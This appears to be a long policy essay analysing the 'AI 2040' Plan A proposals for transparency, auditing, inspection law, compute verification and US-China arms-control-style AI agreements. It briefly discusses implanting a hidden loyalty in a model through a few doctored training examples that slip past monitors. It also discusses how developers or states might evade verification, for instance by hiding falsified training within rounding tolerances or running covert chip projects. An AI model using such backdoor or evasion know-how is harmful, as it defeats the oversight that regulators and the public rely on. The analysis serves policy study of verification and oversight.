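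In that discussion, a member of the team conceded that the public would get almost all the code but only some of the training data. Most of the data would be in the opaque database, where only AI models could examine it. A hidden loyalty could easily come from that data, since a small number of doctored examples might be enough to create it. The conspirators would still have to get those examples past the monitors of two rival governments, which is much harder than anything they would face today. But the public could not check most of the data for itself, so the claim to have eliminated the threat is too strong.

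The team also expects publication to spread power more widely. Companies in other countries could catch up, and dissatisfied users could switch to them. If a company accused a regulator of punishing it for political reasons, the public could look at the evidence. However, companies would still need chips to use the published algorithms, so only those with access to large data centres would catch up.

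Both 1a3orn and Krier are more worried about the state. To verify the deal, governments would tap the cables of the data centres that serve customers. 1a3orn points out that if the whole economy runs on AI, officials could read almost everything. Plan A allows some private use, in which the company keeps no record of the conversation, but only for models behind the frontier. According to 1a3orn, the plan caps fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, partially private use at 100 million, and use with no privacy at 100 billion. If the world reached all three caps, about one-millionth of its AI computing would be fully private.

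1a3orn adds that the plan has elaborate measures to stop governments from leaving the deal but hardly any to make them respect this privacy. Krier similarly thinks the team designed the verification system to catch cheating, not to prevent abuse.

The project replied to Krier that the American government can already look into data centres, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see what it sees. One reader objected that using such powers today uses up a government's political capital. This is fair, because a power that officials have to fight to use is safer than one they use every day. The project told 1a3orn that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that Plan A would still work with much more private use. If so, governments could publish research while recording far fewer of their citizens' conversations.

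### Who would refuse

The companies with the most valuable secrets would lose the most from total research transparency, and they also have the most influence over governments. The team expects leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose it. Companies that have fallen behind would gain, so the industry might not be united. According to Zvi, Boaz Barak of OpenAI has praised the push for transparency, though not everything else in the plan.

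Even a willing American president could not simply order publication. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that the laboratories are private property, that courts would hear their claims, that Congress controls legislation and spending, and that treaties need the Senate's consent. Publication may be even harder to achieve in China. The team wants the public in both countries to see what regulators are doing and why, but Krier asks whether the team knows how the Chinese state works. Kokotajlo's general defence is that it is worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

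Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the project paid to criticise drafts of the scenario, raised two objections in his final critique that apply to publication, though he said little about it directly. He objects that *AI 2040* mixes hopes with forecasts. A reader therefore can't easily tell whether the team predicts that openness would lead to wise regulation or only hopes it would. He also thinks that a deal with China would be sturdier if it grew out of existing domestic rules, and that governments could use a deal imposed from above to consolidate power at home. The second objection favours starting with disclosure laws in each country.

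The team has a less ambitious fallback. Larsen told a reader of the response to Krier that total research transparency is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that filtered transparency would be easier to achieve. Ryan Greenblatt, one of his co-authors, considers verification and very strong transparency the core of the plan, but thinks even a partial or poorly executed version would be worthwhile.

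Cotra reaches a similar position, although she would like total research transparency. She calls it "a very tall order" because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She thinks the world will most likely have to settle for outside auditing, and describes METR's job as building the prototype. She is especially keen on placing auditors inside companies, as METR did for three weeks at Anthropic.

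Like filtered transparency, such auditing lets a few outsiders see a great deal and gives the public an edited report, but it lacks the guarded boundary, the Chinese auditors and, so far, any legal right of entry. Under either arrangement, a company that wants to cheat has to outwit only a small group of busy auditors. If the research were published, the company could not predict what thousands of strangers might look for.

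Auditing has much broader support. The writer Ramez Naam, who calls Plan A's proposals "profoundly authoritarian" in an exchange that Zvi reproduces, favours outside audits. Krier agrees that governments could demand a lot more ordinary transparency from AI companies. Auditing also leaves more room to correct a mistake. Another reader of the *AI 2040* announcement argued that when experts are this unsure, they should prefer plans they can change later. If auditors found that secrecy was doing more harm than leaks would, governments could give more people access, but they could not make a published algorithm secret again.

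## What institutions would have to change

METR's inspectors entered four AI companies in 2026 at the companies' invitation. To make such inspections routine, legislators would have to change what companies may keep secret, what regulators may demand, who pays auditors and how much governments spend on expertise. Governments would also have to disclose some of their own records, which may be harder.

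### Trade secrets and contracts

Confidential reporting to regulators needs little change in trade-secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company can give such information to an American regulator in confidence without losing trade-secret protection, and federal employees who leak it commit a crime.

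A legislature that may want to publish AI safety results should say so before it collects them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered test data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. The court treated the data as property and held that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. But Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress had changed the law to allow disclosure, because it knew the terms by then. However, companies may run fewer tests if they know the results could be published.

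Free-speech law is another obstacle in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. A duty to publish opinions about risk is probably easier to challenge on these grounds than a duty to publish facts.

Contracts are the more immediate problem, because they stop people who already know something from speaking. Since 2016, federal law has protected anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. It does not protect reports of practices that are dangerous but legal. Legislators could extend it to confidential reports of serious danger, and could void any clause that stops an outside evaluator from telling a regulator what it found. Companies would then be less candid with the evaluators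 they invite, so the change would work best alongside inspections that companies cannot refuse.

### Powers to enter, copy and compel

A regulator that can only ask for documents relies on the company to reveal which documents exist. The European Commission's cartel investigators can arrive unannounced, search offices, copy files, seal rooms and question staff about what they find, and the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for obstructing them. But the Commission's AI Office works mainly through formal requests. American inspectors usually need consent or a warrant to enter a business, although the standard for a warrant is lower than in a criminal case. Businesses in a few industries, such as mining and gun dealing, have less protection from inspections.

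AI inspectors would want training logs, test results, records of who used which model, and staff messages about safety. Copying all of this would give thieves a second target. Inspectors could instead read the most sensitive files on the premises and take away a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. They would rarely, if ever, need to copy model weights. They would also need the power to make companies keep records, since they can't inspect logs that no longer exist.

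These powers could let a government harass a company it dislikes. Requiring a judge's approval for searches would reduce that danger but cause some delay. Resident inspectors would be a less confrontational alternative. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally stations at least two at each nuclear power site, where they learn what normal operations look like.

Companies would have to reorganise too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, and found that they often require organisations to limit internal access as well as report to officials. It recommends that each AI company create a team to oversee internal use of its models, set up a board to supervise that team, and restrict access more tightly for more capable models. It also suggests that governments help companies with energy and security in return for more information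 about their internal models. That would give companies a reason to cooperate, but may also make it harder for governments to discipline the companies they help.

### Who pays the auditor

Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Even if the fee cannot depend on the result, an auditor can hope that leniency will get it hired again. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In their experiment, published in 2013, some auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they visited also cut their pollution.

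A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is safe. With so few frontier developers, assigning auditors at random would achieve little unless there were several competent auditors. The common fund is easier to copy, and a levy on large developers could pay for it.

Somebody must also decide who qualifies as an AI auditor. Accounting firms that audit American listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work and gets most of its money from a levy on the listed companies. A similar board for AI could bar auditors with financial ties to developers. If it also set a high technical standard from the start, it might exclude nearly everyone, because most people who can do the work are employed by the companies they would inspect.

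The White House may leave standards to the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation. American stockbrokers have had one since the late 1930s, but a federal agency supervises it and can overturn its decisions. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force, which Clayton helps to lead, has no statutory authority.

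### Evidence in court

Courts have long handled secret software, especially in patent cases. A judge can restrict it to lawyers and outside experts, who often read it in a locked room on a computer with no internet connection. AI cases involve far more material, and the developer may control the machines that hold it. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on computers that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the experts' search results.

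In a case about harm, an expert might need to run the exact version of the model that caused it, with the same instructions and tools. Courts would need the power to make developers preserve retired models after a serious incident, and money to appoint their own technical experts. Users would lose some privacy. In 2025 a judge in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite the company's privacy objections.

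### Staff and budgets

The American office that tests frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the office has stopped publishing its research. Staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the office more influence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a White House official's explanation that coordination with the Commerce Department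 had been poor.

If a specialist costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million pays for 25 specialists for a year and leaves nothing for computing. Putting four resident inspectors at each of five companies would take 20 of them. In June a House committee approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

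Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to government computing worth over £1.5 billion. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the government announced another £120 million in October 2026. But more money will not give the institute a right to see unreleased models, and an institute that relies on companies' goodwill may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

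Recruitment may be harder than funding. The planners of arms inspection also worried about it. *International Inspection* (1959), an article on how an arms inspectorate might work, cites a poll of scientists, engineers and political scientists at Columbia University. Some 68% said they would serve for two years, but only 16% would consider a permanent post. Two-year terms might also suit AI researchers, but they would need a waiting period before returning to a company they had inspected, which would put some of them off.

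### The government's own secrets

The changes described so far would make companies more visible to the state without making the state more visible to anyone, although governments also use powerful AI and might one day train it themselves. In 1958 the American legal scholar Louis Henkin examined whether the United States could lawfully admit arms inspectors. *International Inspection* recounts that he found no major constitutional barrier, but that he was struck by the effect on secrecy and thought the discussion had an air of unreality. He wrote that inspection might entail "the virtual abolition of security classification", along with security checks and prosecutions for espionage.

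Henkin imagined foreigners with free access to government offices. Admitting domestic inspectors with security clearances would be a much smaller change, but even that would be new for much of the military's AI.

The public knows little about how armies and spies use AI. American civilian agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list theirs. Congress's auditors reported in 2022 that the Defense Department had at least 685 AI projects, not counting classified work. In 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The announcements give the sums and the general purpose, but not the error rates or the decisions the models influence. Some of the most detailed information has come from insiders. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about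 Lavender, a system they said had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli army disputed their account.

The American government may also be regulating AI in secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, part of the government already sees much of what transparency advocates want regulators to see. But outsiders can't tell which rules it applies, whether it treats companies equally, or whether it has missed anything.

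Classification rules would have to change. The current US executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but officials in the same agencies make most of the classification decisions. The order also declassifies most records automatically after 25 years, so a file on an AI model from 2026 might stay closed until 2051. A shorter period for AI records, perhaps three years with extensions for specific reasons, would better fit the pace of the technology. Reviewers would have many more files to read, and they would sometimes release something they should have kept secret.

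### The dispute over encryption

On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The New York Times then reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted the companies to confine later work to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei adds that private talks had been under way since the summer, that Google was involved to a lesser extent, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research.

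The two companies confirmed part of the story on December 5. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they did not mention a request to pause. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had made such a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

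Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, responded to the affair on December 4. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure because defenders need time to repair their systems, but objects to slowing the research. She argues that people trust a code because it has survived many attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a stake in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that stake. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, also accepts that responsible communication can mean waiting.

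Goldwasser's distinction settles much of the dispute, but not the fear of theft, since spies can't steal research that a company never does. That fear is a good reason for tight security and perhaps for a small team. It is a weaker reason to stop the research, because a rival might make the same discovery while American defenders knew nothing about it.

The companies can easily justify withholding their methods, but withholding the dates is harder to justify. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so every month without a warning may have exposed more of them. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies expected, and calls the government's handling smart. He may be right, but outsiders cannot judge how prompt anyone was without the dates.

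American patent law handles this kind of secret better. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but it must review the order every year, and the inventor can claim compensation. The number of orders in force is public and has been between 5,000 and 6,500 in recent years. In 1978 the NSA obtained an order against an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and the government withdrew the order after he protested publicly. Requests to pause AI research could carry similar conditions, including a written legal basis, an expiry date and an annual public count.

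The same approach suggests a rough division between what should stay secret and what should not.

| Information | Who should see it | When the public should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and the details of security systems | The developer; inspectors under supervision | Not while they could help an attacker |
| Methods of breaking encryption still in use | The discoverers and the people making repairs | After most users have switched |
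| The existence of a serious weakness | Officials at once | As soon as a warning would help defenders more than attackers |
| Intelligence sources and the limits of particular weapons | Cleared inspectors and legislators | After a long delay, if at all |
| Rules for military AI, total spending and numbers of serious errors | Everyone | Every year |
| Models that officials have blocked or delayed | Cleared legislators at once | Numbers every year; names and reasons after a fixed delay |

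### Answering one question and nothing else

Some information can stay secret if an outsider can learn the one fact that matters. Under structured transparency, a party learns the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. A bartender, for example, needs to know whether a customer is over 18, but an identity card also reveals the customer's address. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) proposes combining technical tools so that the information stays private, the answer reveals no more than intended, and each side can check that the information and the calculation are genuine. The parties also have to agree on who can change the question.

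Suppose a developer says a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and a regulator wants to check this without learning the training method. For a small site, arithmetic may be enough. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format, and about twice as many in a lower-precision one. Even at the faster rate, a site with 10,000 of them would need at least 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors count the chips and confirm that the run lasted 50 days, they know it stayed under that number.

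A site with 100,000 chips could reach the limit in six days, so the regulator would need better evidence:

1. During training, the developer saves its work at 1,000 points, with the code and data for each stretch in between. It immediately gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of every record, so it cannot rewrite the records later.
2. When the run ends, the regulator picks 60 stretches at random.
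3. A sealed computer that both sides have examined repeats those stretches. It counts the operations and checks that each stretch ends where the developer's record shows.
4. The computer reports only whether the records were accurate and whether the total was below 10²⁶.

If the developer had falsified 50 of the 1,000 stretches, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. Repeating 6% of a $300 million run would add roughly $18 million to its cost.

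The developer might still do extra training on chips that it claims are serving customers, so the regulator would have to account for every chip's time. Because of rounding, identical calculations can give slightly different results on different machines. The check would have to allow for these differences, and a developer could hide cheating within that allowance. The regulator could also learn too much by asking too many questions. If it could keep asking about new limits, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the true figure to about a thousandth of the original range.

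*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the simple version, physical inspection of chips, could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. The version with fingerprints and repeated stretches resembles a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Researchers have tested parts of it on small models, but no developer is known to have used it for a frontier one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a fuller system, in which devices copy the traffic between machines and the calculations are then repeated to check them. It proposes switching to zero-knowledge proofs, which establish mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, if these ever become practical at that scale. In a LessWrong discussion of the design, one participant suggests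 verifying the everyday running of models first and relying on later audits until methods for verifying training are ready. In *AI Verification* (2026), the political scientist Ben Harack argues that such tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

Counting operations is easier than judging whether a company followed its own safety policy, a job the research group Forethought would give to AI. *Defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a possible AI auditor that would read all of a company's records, answer questions agreed in advance and then delete its copy. In another sketch, AI systems compare a public body's statements with its internal files and flag contradictions. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon accounting system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Existing watchdogs could use a simple version now,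 with people reviewing the serious findings. Constant access to an institution's files would probably need new laws, and Forethought expects some institutions to resist.

Forethought also warns that tools for confidential cooperation could help companies fix prices, or people organise crimes and even coups. An AI auditor that can verify a safety promise in private can also verify a corrupt one. A law could require every such auditor to be registered and to keep a sealed record of the questions people asked it, which a court could open if necessary.

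### The precedent of company accounts

The United States has forced powerful institutions to disclose their finances before. American share prices fell by almost 90% between 1929 and 1932, and a House committee estimated that half of the $50 billion of securities sold in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless. In early 1933 Ferdinand Pecora, counsel to a Senate committee, used subpoenas to question leading bankers in public. He showed that the National City Bank's securities business had sold Peruvian bonds to the public despite internal warnings about Peru's credit. Congress passed the Securities Act that May, about two months after President Roosevelt asked for it.

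Pecora's hearings are an encouraging example for AI because legislators could already compel testimony, and they used that power to obtain the facts that justified a disclosure law. But they also had political support that came from a national disaster, and nobody should want to wait for an equivalent disaster in AI.

The Securities Act required companies to file detailed information, including independently certified accounts, before selling new securities to the public. Officials could stop a sale if the filing was misleading, and investors could sue directors, underwriters and accountants. In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules and required regular reports from companies listed on stock exchanges.

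Closing the gaps took much longer. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $20 million of assets, which its auditors missed because they had not inspected the warehouses. Physical checks of inventory then became standard. Congress extended regular reporting to large companies traded outside the exchanges only in 1964, and it let auditors largely supervise themselves until 2002, after Enron collapsed.

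Economists still disagree about how much the rules achieved. George Stigler compared new share issues before and after the 1933 law and found little benefit to investors. Michael Greenstone and two colleagues later studied the 1964 extension and found that shares in the newly covered companies gained about 10% relative to shares in similar companies, which suggests that investors valued the change.

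Enforcement has also been expensive. The SEC spends around $2 billion a year, some 200 times CAISI's budget, though it oversees thousands of companies and AI regulators would have only a few large ones to watch. A more important difference is that companies in 1933 wanted the public's money, so the government could make disclosure a condition of raising it. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use isn't selling it, so legislators would have to attach the disclosure duty to something else the developer cannot avoid, such as buying large numbers of chips, starting a big training run or first using the model.

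## Transparency between rival states

Legislators can make disclosure a condition of something their companies need, but nobody can require the United States or China to disclose anything. Each can keep the other's inspectors out, and each has a good reason to, because an inspector checking compliance with an agreement might also learn something that would help its rival win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

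Coe and Vaynman ask why two states would pay to arm when they could in principle reach the same result by bargaining and keep the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, since a state could prove that it was keeping its word by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. They set out to explain why states refuse to give inspectors that access.

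### A minimum and a maximum

In their model, one state can arm and the other watches it. The watching state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes costly action, such as invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to accept the offer, whether to admit monitors, and whether to invest secretly in weapons, an effort that may fail. Monitors sometimes miss a violation but never report one that did not happen. A deal to stop arming lasts only if it meets two requirements:

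- The transparency requirement is that monitors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it does not pay. They need to be more reliable if a cheat could succeed quickly, or if success would greatly change the balance of power.
- The security requirement is that monitors must not learn so much about the other side's weaknesses that their own government would rather exploit them than keep the deal.

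A deal needs enough monitoring to meet the transparency requirement, but no more than the security requirement allows. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security tradeoff. If transparency requires more monitoring than security allows, no level of monitoring will support a deal.

Suppose that country B would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if country A caught it. By the deterrence formula used earlier, A needs a 60% chance of catching B. A's spies and satellites provide 30% by themselves, so inspections must supply the rest. But every ten percentage points that inspections add also reveal secrets worth 5 to A in a conflict. If keeping the deal is worth 20 to A, it will break the deal once it has learned secrets worth more than that, which happens when detection rises above 70%. The two countries can therefore agree on any level from 60% to 70%. Small changes can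 remove that range:

| Situation | Detection A needs | Highest level safe for B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points reveal secrets worth 5 | 60% | 70% | Deal with inspections |
| Ten points reveal secrets worth 10 | 60% | 50% | No deal |
| Secrets worth 10, but satellites alone detect 60% | 60% | Inspections unnecessary | Deal without inspections |
| Secrets worth 5, but undetected cheating gains 360 | 90% | 70% | No deal |

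If inspections revealed only violations, the maximum would disappear. Coe and Vaynman prove that in their model a deal is then always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so A loses nothing by signing, and both sides save money for as long as the deal lasts. This result assumes that the deal itself does not change the balance of power. An AI agreement might not meet that assumption if it gave the weaker side time to catch up.

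### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Spies and satellites could not provide it. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war. Afterwards it kept hiding parts of that programme, along with most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

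Inspectors therefore needed access to almost everything, including Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the security office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was meanwhile encouraging plots against him, and the CIA had agents in the inspection teams.

Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam's safety. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the inspections endangered the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted the inspections and avoided the war if it had not faced a tradeoff between transparency and security. This is hard to know, because Iraq planned to restart its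 programmes once sanctions ended and so did have something to hide, though inspectors could not have discovered that intention by searching sites. The case better supports the more modest claim that a state that refuses inspection may be protecting a different secret from the one its rival suspects.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about any new one. The naval treaties of Washington and London therefore needed no inspections. Air forces and armies were harder to limit because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription gave countries trained reserves that no one could count as soldiers in peacetime.

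Inspections could have dealt with this, as Allied supervision of defeated Germany in the 1920s had shown. But Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it. A government that has fallen behind in AI might likewise fear what inspections would reveal to its allies as well as its enemies.

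During the Cold War, most arms control agreements covered weapons that each superpower could watch from outside. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count.

The 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles was an exception, because those missiles were small and mobile, and satellites could miss them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors near stealth technology. The Americans later asked for access to just one missile factory. They devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership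 concluded that its generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Both governments knew that some cheating might go undetected, but they thought the chance of catching it was still high enough.

Coe and Vaynman estimate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But they chose the cases themselves, and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics or to leaders' belief that they could win the race. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks block deals largely because neither side will accept inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. That may be true of some hawks, but others would probably oppose any deal with a rival.

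### When the weapon is also a product

Inspection is harder when a technology has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) studies 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves and finds that two properties matter most. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspections must be more intrusive when observers cannot tell the uses apart, and they expose more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

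| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: the fewest obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: states resist close inspection but also need less of it |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". AI software seems to belong there, though placing a technology in one box or another takes judgement, and they do not think technology alone decides whether states cooperate. The same model can help a company find flaws in its own network or an army find flaws in someone else's, and switching between these uses takes only a new instruction. Its users include banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies, so an inspector who could read everything a model did would learn far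 more than whether a state was complying with an agreement.

Hardware is a better subject for a treaty. Even Friedman, who is otherwise very sceptical of *AI 2040*, agrees that big data centres, chip factories and power supplies are easier to observe than software development.

A comparison in Coe and Vaynman's article suggests which rules on AI would be easiest to check. Making material for nuclear weapons requires large, slow plants, so inspectors can watch a handful of places. Turning the material into bombs takes little space or time and could happen at many military bases. A limit on the size of AI training runs resembles a ban on making the material, because inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres. Checking a limit on how armies use finished models would require inspecting every base with a computer.

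Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to endanger a closed state more than an open one, since a closed state has more left to reveal, including corruption and quarrels within its government. Friedman similarly thinks China is much better at building infrastructure than at letting outsiders audit it. The same inspection could therefore be a much bigger concession for China in Inner Mongolia than for the United States in Texas.

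### What inspectors can and cannot count

To verify an AI agreement, inspectors would have to check that a state was using its declared chips as it claimed, and that it had no undeclared ones. The sealed computers and digital fingerprints described earlier would help with the declared chips. Finding undeclared ones would require counting chips and buildings and measuring electricity use.

Outsiders can do some of this counting without permission. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of the largest sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as one of several ways to monitor a future agreement.

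Nobody can count algorithmic secrets the way they can count chips, and intentions are even harder to check. A state that plans to break an agreement next year may own exactly the same chips as one that plans to keep it. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 better lie detectors, along with checks that protect private information, would make each government very confident that the other had no covert project. A government that signed an agreement in 2030 would have to rely on other methods for years before these tools were available.

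### How many chips could go missing

According to Friedman, *AI 2040* allows about three years to bring nearly all the world's AI chips under joint American and Chinese inspection. Inspectors would trace existing chips through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team estimates this search would find 98.5% of them. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

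Independent researchers expect to find somewhat less. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a million chips would stay unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total they considered, whereas 1.5% would be about 300,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reports alone account for nearly 300,000. The suppliers' sales records evidently did not track where these chips ended up.

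However, many of the smuggled chips may be serving customers in ordinary commercial data centres, which China could declare if it signed an agreement. The share of missing chips should also shrink as the world makes more. *AI 2040* assumes computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, of which 660,000 would be a third of 1%. The estimate of 98.5% is therefore much more plausible if governments begin tracking new chips soon than if they wait until the day they sign.

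It also relies on a short list of chip factories. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement cited press reports that a team in China, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine. According to the reports, the government wanted working chips from it by 2028. If China could make its own machines, inspectors might have to look for secret chip factories as well as secret data centres.

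### What a covert project could do with them

The AI Futures Project calculates that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. One branch of the group's scenario follows a covert Chinese project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. A reader in the group's discussion thread inferred from this branch that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and couldn't see why it should take so long when the pause had begun only about a year before the leading companies would have reached it.

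A member of the team replied that progress depends heavily on compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research in 2029, and the covert project would have roughly one two-hundredth as much compute for research. It could copy published methods, but it would lack the larger supply of hardware that the plan relies on for most progress.

The size of the covert project is an assumption. In this branch it has 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 1.5% of about 33 million if the percentage applies only to China's chips. If 1.5% of the world's chips went missing, that would be 3 million H100-equivalents, six times as many. Astral Codex Ten uses the 1.5% figure in both ways.

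The leak of new methods matters even more. If research speed were exactly proportional to compute, the covert project would need 200 years to do what the open projects do in one. In the earlier example, total research transparency eventually let a covert project do 100 times as much with its chips, which would cut the 200 years to two. Algorithmic security made its chips only 2.6 times as productive, which would cut the time to 77 years. These figures aren't forecasts, because research usually slows by less than the cut in chips and the better methods would take years to arrive. But an estimate of "more than a decade" depends on a guess about how much will leak.

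The team expects a covert project to fail. It thinks others would very likely detect a project of this size, but it is less sure of this than of how long the project would take. A reader put the chance that spies would expose a project at more than 70% in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, and added that chips mostly wear out within about five years. In the deterrence model, a 70% chance would deter a state that could gain up to about 2.3 times what it would lose, but not one that expected to rule the world.

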